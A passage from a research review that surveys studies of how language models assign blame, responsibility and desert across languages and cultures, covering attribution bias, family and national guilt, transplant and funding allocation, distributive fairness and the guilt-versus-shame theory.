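This *d* is a difference between probabilities, not Cohen's *d*. If a model assigns 50% to effort, 20% to ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to luck, *d* is 0.4 and the explanation is mostly internal. Such an explanation gives the person credit for a success and attributes a failure to a fault in the person.

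The models often explained the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people by internal causes. When a second person had failed at the same task, all three models favoured internal causes even more. Overall, the smallest model, Aya Expanse 8B, explained outcomes mostly by luck and difficulty, while Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied more on effort. The prompts gave few details about the circumstances, so no explanation was clearly correct, and only the differences between groups indicate bias.

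The study varies the nationality of the person being judged but doesn't vary the cultural perspective from which the judgment is made. A model that attributes a Korean student's failure to laziness may be repeating a foreign stereotype of Koreans rather than expressing a Korean view of failure.

Lee and Holyoak's experiment used translated stories whose characters had local names. If a model judges the Korean version of such a story more harshly, the cause could be the Korean language or a bias about Korean people. To separate these causes, researchers should also run the Korean story with American names and the English story with Korean names.

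*A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (Shiotani, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2026) tests language models for stereotypes in Japanese. Each case offers two replies that give the same advice for different reasons. In one, someone needs a stamp from the top of a cupboard and can ask either Mayuko, who is Japanese, or Lucas, who is Dutch and standing closer. Both replies recommend Lucas, one because he is Dutch and so presumably tall, the other because he is nearby. The model has to choose the unbiased reply, using a definition in the prompt.

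Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.1% of the 216 questions correctly, GPT-5.2 98.1% and GPT-4o 81.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because the researchers selected cases in which it originally chose the biased reply. One version of Qwen3 scored 48.1%, about the same as guessing, while a version that reasons before answering scored 95.8%. The 216 questions come from only 27 cases, each asked with two orders of the replies and four sets of instructions. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 22 of the 27 cases.

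All the questions in this benchmark are in Japanese and concern stereotypes that matter in Japan, so it doesn't compare cultures. It also doesn't test whether a model explains conduct as Japanese people do. Six native speakers, who could also answer "undecidable", agreed with the researchers' labels only 72% of the time on average, and in seven of the 27 cases only three of the six agreed. The best models matched the labels more often than the native speakers did, so their high scores show that they can apply the researchers' definition of bias, not that they share the judgment of Japanese readers.

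## Responsibility of families, organisations and nations

Most tests of how language models assign blame focus on the person who acted. Very few cover whether that person's family, employer or country shares the blame, and no published study seems to have tested this with the same cases in several languages. The available evidence comes from related questions, such as whether paying a bribe is acceptable when officials are corrupt, or whether a witness should report a relative.

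### One member's cheating

The closest test of shared blame uses groups invented for the experiment. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted AI agents into teams with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them divide points among one another for ten rounds. Chen then added events to the record, including news that a teammate had cheated.

The agents punished the cheater and spared the rest of the team. With 14 of 15 OpenAI models, the cheater's share fell to zero. With 14 of the 15, the agents' preference for other teammates over the rival team also changed by less than one point out of ten. But agents reported less pride in the team with every model, and with 14 models nearly all of them gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. Claude models varied more in this choice. Agents running Haiku 4.5 always gave up the point, those running Sonnet 5.5 did so 12%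 of the time, and those running Opus 5.5 never did.

The innocent teammates fared worse when the team tolerated the wrongdoing. In another version, two teammates targeted an agent for five rounds while the others went along with it. With 12 of the 15 models, the victim then gave far less even to teammates who hadn't targeted it. Chen's explanation is that repeated behaviour shows what the group accepts, whereas a single act changes one member's reputation. The victim might be blaming the others for their complicity or just expecting bad treatment from them, and the points don't show which.

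These teams have no kinship or shared past, and Chen didn't vary the language, but the results suggest that current models don't automatically penalise everyone who shares a label with the wrongdoer.

### Acting under unreliable institutions

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested the idea that a model might learn a more lenient attitude to bribery from text in the languages of places where officials are often corrupt. People there may come to treat a bribe as a sensible way of coping, and may write about it that way.

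In the main study, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated the acceptability of acts in 39 stories from 1 to 5. The nine languages used ranged from Danish, whose speakers live under some of the world's most reliable institutions, to Bengali. Fifteen stories explicitly described an institution's failure. In one, a police officer demands cash from an innocent driver, who knows that contesting the charge is expensive and rarely works. Fifteen matching stories were ambiguous about the institution. In the driver's case, he knows only that some challenges succeed and others fail. He pays in both versions. Nine control stories did not involve institutions. In one of these, someone pretends to be ill to avoid a friend's celebration.

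For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and took the standard deviation of the nine averages. The table gives the mean of these standard deviations across the three stories on each topic.

| What the person does | Ambiguous stories | Explicit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Pays an official who asks for money | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Protests against the government | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Evades tax or import duty | 0.18 | 0.20 |
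| Reports an employer or colleague | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Favours a relative or friend | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The differences between languages were small for a five-point scale. Powdthavee had predicted a larger spread for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones. It was slightly larger (0.18 against 0.15 on average), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Only the ambiguous stories varied significantly more than the control stories. Powdthavee concludes that models have absorbed institutional experience from each language, but that naming corruption openly triggers a uniform trained response that hides it.

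Two differences in the study's design could each have widened the spread for the ambiguous stories. These stories had one literal translation per language, while the other ratings averaged two versions, which would even out some quirks of translation. The rating question also named the act in the explicit and control stories ("the person's decision to pay the officer") but asked only about "the decision described" in the ambiguous ones. In an earlier study by Powdthavee with the same languages, the control stories had an average spread of 0.20, more than the ambiguous stories had in the main study.

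A stricter test of the theory is whether ratings differ most between languages whose speakers live under the most different institutions. Powdthavee measured the institutional distance between languages *i* and *j* from three indices, covering corruption, the rule of law and press freedom:

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{3} (z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2}$$

Here z_ik is the standardised score on index k for the community that speaks language i. If the theory is right, the average gap between two languages' ratings should grow with D. For the ambiguous stories, the correlation between D and the gap was weak, at 0.16, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). After seeing that the Chinese pairs didn't fit, Powdthavee removed Chinese, and the correlation rose to 0.52 (p = 0.03). He presents this analysis as exploratory. The explicit stories are another reason for caution, because their correlation was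 0.38 in the earlier study and −0.28 in the main one.

The Chinese exception fits a simpler account, in which models judge differently in languages they handle less well. China's score on the corruption index (42, where higher is cleaner) is close to India's (38) and far from Denmark's (89), yet the ratings in Chinese were nearly the same as those in Danish and very different from those in Hindi. Models have far more Chinese text than Hindi text to learn from, and Farid and colleagues found that models' Hindi answers were often unreliable. Powdthavee instead suggests that training pulls Chinese answers towards Western values and that DeepSeek moderates political content in Chinese. Both may be true, but a theory about institutions then needs a separate explanation for one of its most informative cases. The Hindi results also fit that theory poorly, because models were most permissive in Hindi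 even though the corruption scores for Thai, Indonesian and Bengali speakers are worse.

The two nepotism stories had the smallest spreads among the ambiguous stories. The spread was 0.040 for a manager who hires a relative over the best candidate and 0.047 for an official who gives a contract to a friend's company. Powdthavee suggests that moral intuitions about nepotism are more stable across cultures, and that the institution involved is social rather than part of the state. But the ambiguous versions of these stories give little reason to doubt that an institution works, since they mention only that qualifications and formal criteria don't always predict performance. The explicit version of the hiring story adds that family loyalty matters in the manager's society and that the relative needs the job, and its spread was about four times as large (0.158). This is only one story, but it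 suggests that responses may differ more across languages when a story includes a reason to favour kin.

The models might also rate nepotism so harshly in every language that their ratings have little room to differ. Nobody asked speakers of the nine languages to rate the stories, so the similarity of the models' ratings doesn't show that the societies agree.

All of these ratings concern individuals. They indicate how far an institution's failings excuse the driver who pays, but not how much blame the police force deserves. Adding that question to the traffic story would make it a test of organisational responsibility.

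### Reporting a relative's crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) deals more directly with families. It tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases where someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crimes ranged from minor, such as padding a travel claim by $20, to critical, such as padding a budget by $20,000 with fabricated slips. For each case, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

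The models predicted that people report about half of the crimes, and fewer when the offender is close to the witness. Closeness had less effect on the models' answers about what is right and what they would do themselves. On average, they judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases, and answered that they would report at a similar rate. In one case, a witness's best friend breaks into a home and takes the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right, but that people don't do it because they feel loyal to a friend.

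The gap varies across language models. One of four post-trained OLMo models in the same study called reporting right in 58% of cases but predicted that people would report in 75%.

Loyalty to a wrongdoer is different from sharing his guilt. A woman who keeps quiet about her brother's burglary out of loyalty may still think that he alone is guilty. Her neighbours can blame her for her silence without holding her responsible for the burglary. Someone who believes that a family shares its members' guilt might hide the crime to protect the family's name, or might report it and offer to repay the victims. How often a model favours reporting a relative therefore can't show whether its answers treat guilt as shared by the family.

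All the prompts were in English, so the study can't show whether the models give loyalty more weight in other languages. It does raise the possibility that their verdicts reflect some cultures' morality more than others', because some traditions, including several in East and South Asia, treat duties to relatives as central to morality. Testing this would require people's judgments of what a witness *ought* to do. Four annotators judged whether 80 of the cases should be reported, but the researchers compared their answers with the models' predictions of what people do, which is a different question.

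### Nations and wartime atrocities

Questions about nations involve disputed history as well as moral judgment. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Some were about the responsibility for the Holocaust of groups such as the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN), or of individuals such as Stepan Bandera, who led one of its wings. Others covered dates, perpetrators or victim numbers, including for atrocities against Poles and Ukrainians.

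The researchers collected the answers in September 2023 from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, and asked each chatbot each question only once per language. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

Accuracy varied sharply with the language. On general questions about the Holocaust, including those about group responsibility, about 70% of Bard's and ChatGPT's answers in English agreed with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts, compared with about 20% of Bing Chat's answers in Russian. The score combines answers about responsibility and about facts such as the number of victims, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots' answers about who was guilty changed with the language.

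Some of the errors resemble a national version of events, but weak knowledge of the history explains the results at least as well as a different idea of collective guilt does. In Ukrainian, Bard falsely claimed that Bandera had personally rejected Nazi ideas, and that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom of 1941. However, ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians, a subject that a chatbot with a Ukrainian perspective should have known well. Bard also invented details in more than half of its answers overall.

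ChatGPT sometimes addressed collective guilt directly. In one answer it warned that blaming a whole nationality for what a few collaborators did is neither accurate nor fair, and it often cautioned against generalising about groups. Whether or not collective blame is ever justified, a test needs to distinguish blaming the OUN from blaming Ukrainians. The OUN had leaders and could adopt policies, whereas most Ukrainians had no say in what it did, so a model can condemn the organisation and refuse to condemn the nationality without contradicting itself.

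Newer research shows that the prompt language can still change which nation's people a model mentions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages. The models named Alexander Popov, the Russian claimant to the invention of radio, in 85% of answers to Russian questions but in only about half of the answers in other languages. The researchers acknowledge that this may only reflect how often names appear together in each language's text. The prompt language could also affect which perpetrators and victims a model mentions. A model that mentions a massacre in Polish but omits it in Ukrainian would appear to assign guilt differently, even if it applied the same principle in both languages.

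Differences between languages depend on the topic. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), answers in all the languages tested agreed almost perfectly on a statement about the Holocaust in Romania. They diverged on statements tied to national narratives. For example, the Hungarian answers differed from the others on a statement about demography.

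A model can also judge nations unequally within one language. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models English descriptions of war crimes and other violations, then swapped the names of the aggressor and the victim. The models assigned responsibility less consistently for countries in conflict or political tension than for fictional and uncontested ones, by an average of 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family were especially inconsistent in cases involving China. Comparisons between languages should therefore include fictional countries, because a verdict on Russia that differs between languages may reflect a view of Russia rather than of national guilt.

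### A test of family guilt

Lee and Holyoak's story about a factory owner's grandson suggests how to test models on families directly. The test would use the bookkeeper's theft and ask about a second person, who could be his mother, his cousin or an unrelated neighbour. She could have known nothing of the theft or have known and kept quiet, and she could have had no part in it or have helped him get the job by recommending him. Combining these gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions, which a model would read in, say, English and Korean.

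The model would rate from 0 to 10, in separate fresh conversations, how much she is to blame, how strongly she ought to apologise, and how much she ought to help repay the clients. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also gives models separate tasks on responsibility and blame, because an excuse can reduce blame without removing responsibility. Compensation needs its own question because, as Barrett and Saxe note, in many societies an offender's whole family helps negotiate and pay it, even if most of them knew nothing about the offence.

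The most informative versions are those in which she knew nothing and had no part. If she knew, or recommended a son she had reason to distrust, people anywhere could blame her for her own conduct. For the innocent versions, the effect of kinship in language L is

$$K_L = B_L(\text{mother}) - B_L(\text{neighbour})$$

where B is the average blame rating. The ratings below are invented.

| | Mother | Neighbour | K |
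|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Korean, first possible result | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Korean, second possible result | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The mother's rating is 1.5 points higher in both Korean results than in English. In the first, the neighbour's rating rises by the same amount, so kinship matters more than in English only in the second.

A larger K would still not show that the model had learned a Korean notion. In Lee and Holyoak's study, Koreans gave more than Americans whatever the family tie, so the first result might be closer to how Koreans judge, and the second might reflect a stereotype of Korean families. To check this, researchers would need Koreans and Americans to rate the same 12 versions.

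The evidence would favour a culture-specific notion of family guilt if both the blame for the innocent mother and the pattern across all 12 versions moved towards the local ratings. The shift should also persist when researchers change the wording, the task or the characters' names.

Several results would count against it. If only the compensation rating rose, the change would concern what families owe, not their guilt. If blame rose only for a mother who knew about the theft, the model would be rating her silence more harshly. If an innocent member of the bookkeeper's chess club received as much extra blame as his mother, the effect would come from membership of any group, not family in particular.

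## What people deserve: merit, need and self-inflicted harm

People who agree that someone caused his own trouble can still disagree about whether he deserves less help because of it. Researchers have tested language models on this question with cases about transplants, charity and bonuses. But no published study seems to have compared models' answers in several languages with how people in several societies judge the same cases.

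### Two patients and one kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. The patient who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly. The human baseline comes from *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), which gave people the same stories.

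The newer study covers 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from April 2026. Seven answered both with and without reasoning first, which makes 19 configurations. In the first set of stories, Patient A gets the kidney because of B's habit. The models then rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible B was for three things.

| Is Patient B responsible for... | People | All models | Models that reasoned first | Models that answered directly |
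|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit? | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the kidney failure? | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the transplant? | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The models that reasoned before answering nearly matched people on all three questions. Giving up the habit after the diagnosis hardly changed how responsible people and models held B for the habit, but it lowered their ratings of his responsibility for missing the transplant, by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models.

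In the second set of stories, the models had to decide who gets the kidney. B has already quit, and his doctor expects him to do as well as A after a transplant. About 68% of people gave the kidney to A, while the models chose "decide randomly" 83% of the time. Models that reasoned first picked A in 9% of their answers, and the others in 25%. Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always picked A. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B about a fifth of the time, compared with 3% of people.

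The models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of B's habit, averaging 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for people. But neither group was asked directly which patient deserved the kidney, and some people may have picked A because they doubted the doctor's forecast.

Ignorance also affected the models' ratings more than people's. The models rated B's responsibility for his kidney failure at 5.1 out of 7 when he knew his habit was dangerous, but 2.1 when he could not easily have learned this. People's average ratings on this question differed by at most 0.4 between versions. Models excused a misinformed patient roughly as readily as one who had no access to the facts, and it made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI.

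The human samples were largely Western and educated, so the study shows a gap between models and people but doesn't show one between cultures. It also doesn't establish a general Western view of ignorance, since in the study by Barrett and colleagues, people in Los Angeles largely excused a man who hit someone because of an honest mistake. Judgments elsewhere could be closer to the models' or further away.

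### What the word "fault" changes

Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether it would be B's own fault if he lost the kidney because of his habit. The models averaged 2.9 out of 7 and people averaged 4.8. The gap is much larger than for "responsible", and they conclude that models will rate a patient as responsible but tend not to rate him as at fault.

The "responsible" and "fault" stories differ in more than that word, though. B still has his habit in half of the "responsible" stories, but he has quit in all of the "fault" stories. The "fault" average also includes stories in which he didn't know the risk. When B had quit, the models averaged 2.92 out of 5 for "responsible". When he had quit and had known the risk, they averaged 3.82 out of 7 for "fault". Both figures are just below the middle of their scales, so the lower overall ratings for "fault" seem to come mostly from the stories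 and not from the word.

The order of the questions may also matter. The question about fault came after the models had chosen a patient and answered whether it was unfair to take the habit into account. If a model had just answered that it was unfair, then answering that B had only himself to blame would contradict its previous answer.

A cleaner test would change only the word, from "responsible" to "at fault", and keep the story, scale and order the same. It would have to do this separately in each language, because the Korean words for these terms may not differ in the same way as the English ones.

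### Why more reasoning widens the gap

Seven models could answer with or without reasoning first. When they reasoned, their ratings of B's responsibility rose by 0.36 points for the kidney failure and 0.56 points for missing the transplant. They became no more willing to favour A, and random choices rose from 81.5% to 88%. Reasoning therefore brought their responsibility ratings closer to people's but moved their decisions slightly further away.

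Two models account for most of the change in decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked A in 33% of its answers without reasoning and 2% with reasoning, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 59% to 46%. The other five picked A at most 5% of the time with or without reasoning, so their rates had little room to fall.

Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning in 279 answers where a model rated B as highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of them, the model acknowledged B's responsibility but set it aside because the patients should be treated equally. Longer reasoning may lead a model both to take B's conduct more seriously and to consider the argument for ignoring it.

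That evidence is limited. The researchers classified the reasoning mainly by keywords, and almost any defence of a random choice will mention fairness. For the two GPT models, they could read only the explanation written for the user. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its choice.

### Rejecting desert or avoiding a choice

The models' answers may reflect a principle that past fault shouldn't affect medical care. Or the models may just tend to avoid stating a preference between two patients, which the random option lets them do.

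To check whether models picked the third option just to avoid a choice, Hosseini and colleagues gave five models different names for it. The models chose it 79% of the time as "decide randomly", 78% as "leave it to chance" and 74% as "flip a coin", but only 59% as "decline to choose". If the option were only a way to avoid a choice, "decline to choose" should have been at least as popular. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the third option every time, whatever its name, so their answers fit either avoidance or a preference for chance.

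A model also seems to have become more likely to choose at random as it went through one similar story after another in the same conversation. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, though they were still the most common response.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. When the models could flip a coin instead of choosing, they rarely did, and less often than people. If the patients differed only in how much they drank, the models generally favoured the lighter drinker. In a related test that varied age, drinking and general health, people gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

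Dickerson and colleagues did not say that both patients would do equally well after the transplant, so a model could have favoured the lighter drinker because it expected the kidney to last longer. The stories in the newer study rule out that reason, and most models then stop using a patient's habits to choose. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree on whether models count habits that people can be blamed for, such as drinking, against a patient.

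A version about hip replacements supports the same conclusion. In this story, smoking doesn't cause the hip disease but makes healing after surgery harder. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the non-smoker in 85% of these cases, although it always chose at random when smokers needed a kidney or treatment for lung cancer. Across all the models, the difference between the hip cases and the other two conditions could be due to chance.

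In an older result, models often gave a patient's record of serious crimes priority over drinking or having children to support, while people were more willing to weigh these factors against each other. This is harder to explain by medical prospects, because a criminal record does little to predict whether a transplant will succeed, so those models may have been judging what the patient deserved. Overall, the evidence favours a narrow version of the claim that models reject desert: most of the models from 2026 don't decide who gets treatment on the basis of an unhealthy habit alone.

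### Need that people brought on themselves

Models penalise people for causing their own problems when the help is money. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical costs, rent or education. The appeals gave different causes for the need. One person can't pay the rent because he was laid off after weak sales, another because he quit his job to look for a better one, and a third because he lost his job after his drinking made him miss shifts. A fourth lost his job in the same way as the third but has been sober for more than 30 days.

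| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Outside cause instead of the person's own choice | $469 more |
| Person's own choice instead of a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | $691 more |
| Stigmatised cause with steps to recover instead of without them | $795 more |

The models responded to some differences between the appeals but not others. The typical model split the money equally every time when otherwise identical appeals had names suggesting different races or genders, but did so 3% of the time when only the cause of the need differed.

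The same model can ignore fault in one setting and weigh it heavily in another. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both this study and the transplant study, always chose at random between a smoker and a non-smoker who needed a kidney, but the cause of a person's need shifted its evaluations of funding requests by an average of 0.79 standard deviations.

The stakes may explain this, since a smaller grant is a milder penalty than losing a kidney. Or the models may have been predicting how much good the money would do. Someone who has stopped drinking is more likely to keep his next job, so the extra $795 could reward his effort or reflect his better prospects. Lukk did not hold those prospects equal. A follow-up could add a sentence to every appeal saying that the money will help each person equally, then measure how much of the difference remains.

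Lukk compared the results with a theory that Western publics judge welfare claimants on five criteria: control over the problem, attitude, past contributions, shared identity and level of need. The models followed the expected pattern for control. But no people judged these appeals, which were all in English and set in the United States. If the models gave the same answers in Seoul or Lagos, they might or might not match opinion there.

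### Rewarding the individual or the group

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested four American models, including GPT-4, and four Chinese ones, including Ernie 4.0, on questions about values. In one question, a professor offers a bonus point for filling in a course evaluation and can give it either to each student who does so or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models chose to reward individual students, while the Chinese models GLM-4, Qwen and Ernie 3.5 chose the group reward.

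The published answers are largely about incentives, although the disagreement appears to be about who deserves the point. Gemini's answer was that more students would respond if their reward didn't depend on others. Qwen's was that a shared target would encourage participation and build a sense of community, but that if the class missed the target, only the students who had responded should get the point. Qwen's solution therefore includes the individual reward that supposedly sets the American models apart.

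The American models received the question in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so the difference could come from the language or from how the developers trained the models. Karinshak and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 in Chinese or Qwen in English, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

The difference was also much smaller across the 100 questions on this theme. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more support for collective action and shared rewards, the Chinese models averaged 4.84 and the American ones 4.59. A 2004 international survey found a gap in the same direction between people in China (4.56) and the United States (4.17).

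Even the size of the models' gap is uncertain. Four language models scored the answers, and two of them, GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0, had also written some of the answers. Karinshak and colleagues combined the four models' scores using an equation fitted to 144 answers that people had rated. The equation subtracted 0.37 points from the score of every answer in Chinese, which is more than the gap of about 0.26 points.

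The correction matters even more for the theme of rewarding people for improvement and excellence. The American models scored slightly higher on it (4.53 against 4.37), but without the correction the Chinese models would have scored higher. One question on this theme asked whether employees in the same role should receive equal or merit-based bonuses. An up-to-date study could start with that question, since it is much closer to desert than the one about course evaluations.

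### Equal shares and the greatest total benefit

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares models with people on how to divide goods fairly. In an example from the paper, two people, here called Ana and Ben, divide three objects. Ana values the objects at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The table shows four ways to divide them.

| Aim | Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
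|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit | Third object | First object | 35 | 35 |
| No envy | First object | Second object | 45 | 40 |
| Most for whoever has least | First object | Second and third | 45 | 65 |
| Greatest total benefit | First and third | Second object | 80 | 40 |

In this problem, benefiting everyone equally means throwing the second object away. People often preferred equal outcomes in problems of this kind, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely proposed them unless the division also left nobody envious. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of possible divisions, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. These two models may have favored equal divisions but failed to work them out.

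*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) found that several models told to be fair put the group's total benefit ahead of equal benefits. Stating the goal as a mathematical objective worked better than mentioning "fairness", because the models tended to mix that word with their own ideas of what is fair. The same could happen with "deserve". If a model understands the word differently in different languages, it may treat a translated question as a request for a different judgment.

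Models can also be stricter than people about their own share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) had models play one of four pirates dividing a treasure and compared their answers with those of 150 people who saw the same cases. The models strongly favoured divisions in which no pirate would prefer another's share, and were less willing than people to accept weaker standards of fairness. They almost never agreed to a swap that made them worse off and another pirate better off, though some people did. Newer models weren't necessarily closer to people. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer as the person it was matched with 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model.

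None of the pirates had worked harder for the treasure or needed it more, and Han and colleagues deliberately left out merit and need. In the other two studies, the people receiving goods differed in what they wanted, not in what they had done. These experiments can show whether a model favors equality or total benefit, but not whom it treats as more deserving.

The evidence on need is thin too. In the older transplant study, people favoured patients with more dependants, while the models disagreed with one another. GPT-4o preferred the patient with more dependants if nothing else differed, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. Dependants are other people who need the patient, so this doesn't quite test whether the patient's own need strengthens his claim.

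### What a cross-cultural test would need

A useful test could borrow the design of the human experiments on merit and luck, in which people decide whether to redistribute two workers' pay. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) sorts the people who make these decisions into three groups. Egalitarians always equalise the pay, and libertarians never change it. Meritocrats equalise it when the difference is entirely due to luck, and redistribute less as luck matters less. If one worker has $10 and the other has $2, the three groups would make these transfers:

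| Type | Difference due only to luck | Difference due partly or wholly to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $4 | $4 |
| Libertarian | $0 | $0 |
| Meritocrat | $4 | Less than $4 |

A model that transfers $4 after a lottery could be following an egalitarian or a meritocratic rule, so it also has to judge cases where one worker earned more by performing better. Researchers would need to vary the reason for the better performance, such as longer hours, natural talent or an easier task, because two societies might both reward merit but disagree about whether talent counts. They should also vary need separately, for example by giving the lower-paid worker a sick child. Finally, they should state that the decision won't affect how hard anyone works in future. Otherwise a judgment about incentives could look like one about desert, as it did with the professor's bonus point.

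Each model should receive the same cases in every language, with the workers' names and country varied separately. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) varied the language of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. It compared English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, and in one version the second player's winnings differed significantly between Gujarati and both English and Hindi. This result alone can't show that notions of desert differ by language, because a player can offer more only to avoid a refusal. That reason doesn't apply when a model divides pay between two other workers.

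People in each society would have to judge the same cases as the models, and researchers should ask both groups who deserves more and, as a separate question, how to divide the money. The transplant study shows why both questions are necessary. Suppose a model rates the more productive worker as more deserving in both Norwegian and English, but splits the pay equally only in Norwegian. Its judgments of merit would then be the same in both languages, and the difference would be in how much weight it gives merit relative to equality.

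## Guilt and shame as emotions

The bookkeeper's mother might feel guilty about the theft, ashamed of it, or both. A popular theory holds that some societies rely more on guilt and others on shame, though the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Researchers have tested whether language models reproduce this difference, and the models tested so far often confuse the two emotions.

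### Guilt cultures and shame cultures

The theory of guilt and shame cultures comes from the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict, who studied Japan for the US government during the Second World War and published *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* in 1946. In a guilt culture, as she defined it, people develop a conscience that troubles them even when nobody else knows what they did, and confessing brings relief. In a shame culture, people behave well because others are watching, or because they imagine others are. Confessing brings no relief, since it only makes the fault public. Benedict thought Japan relied more on shame and the United States more on guilt, but she also wrote that Japanese people sometimes felt intense private guilt and that Americans felt ashamed of things like dressing wrongly for an occasion.

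Japanese scholars soon objected that Benedict had mistaken the ideology of one class for the culture of a people, and a time of upheaval for normal life. Lummis, in *Ruth Benedict's Obituary for Japan*, adds that her chief informant passed on the official ideology of wartime Japan. He also points out that her 1943 report on Germany described Nazism as a recent regime that had failed to win over much of the population, while her book treated Japanese militarism as Japanese culture itself. Her terms "guilt culture" and "shame culture" nevertheless became ordinary expressions in Japanese. A model could therefore learn the theory from Japanese text as well as English, and repeat it whether or not it describes Japanese people accurately.

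If the theory were right, being watched should affect behaviour more in some countries than in others. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho et al., 2025) tested this with 7,978 people, who chose between a selfish and a generous way to split real money with a stranger. Some could avoid finding out how their choice would affect the stranger, which makes it easier to be selfish without feeling guilty. Others had full information, and some of them also knew that all participants would be able to see their choice online.

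Across the 20 countries, people were less generous when they could avoid inconvenient information. Making their choices public made almost no difference, even in countries where people reported more shame relative to guilt. But as Molho notes in a summary of the study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, the audience was anonymous strangers. The bookkeeper's mother would probably care much more about her neighbours' opinion.

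Other evidence counts against a simple division. A review in *A multidimensional approach to the relationship between individualism-collectivism and guilt and shame* found no consistent link between guilt or shame and how individualist or collectivist a society is. In *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, Americans and Indians rated how much shame they would feel in 75 situations. The two countries' average ratings correlated at 0.72, so they broadly agreed on which situations are more shameful, though they could still differ in how much shame they feel overall.

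Guilt and shame are hard to compare across cultures partly because the words for them don't match exactly between languages. Silfver-Kuhalampi, Fontaine and colleagues, in *Cultural differences in the meaning of guilt and shame*, found that speakers of different languages distinguish the two in very similar ways. Guilt involves concern for others and a wish to put things right, while shame involves feeling exposed and wanting to withdraw. But according to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, the usual translation of "shame" is closer in meaning to embarrassment in some languages and to guilt in others. Three studies of Mandarin speakers, reported in *Understanding Shame and Guilt in Chinese Culture*, found that their words for such emotions fall into three clusters rather than two. A test that offers only "guilt" and "shame" may therefore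 divide these emotions differently from how Chinese speakers would.

### Pride and shame in English and Japanese

An early test of models, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-3 six situations that could cause either pride or shame, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to continuations such as "I feel proud" and "I feel ashamed" in English and Japanese. They expected pride to be more likely in English and shame in Japanese, because earlier research had found that Americans express pride more openly and that Japanese people accept shame more readily.

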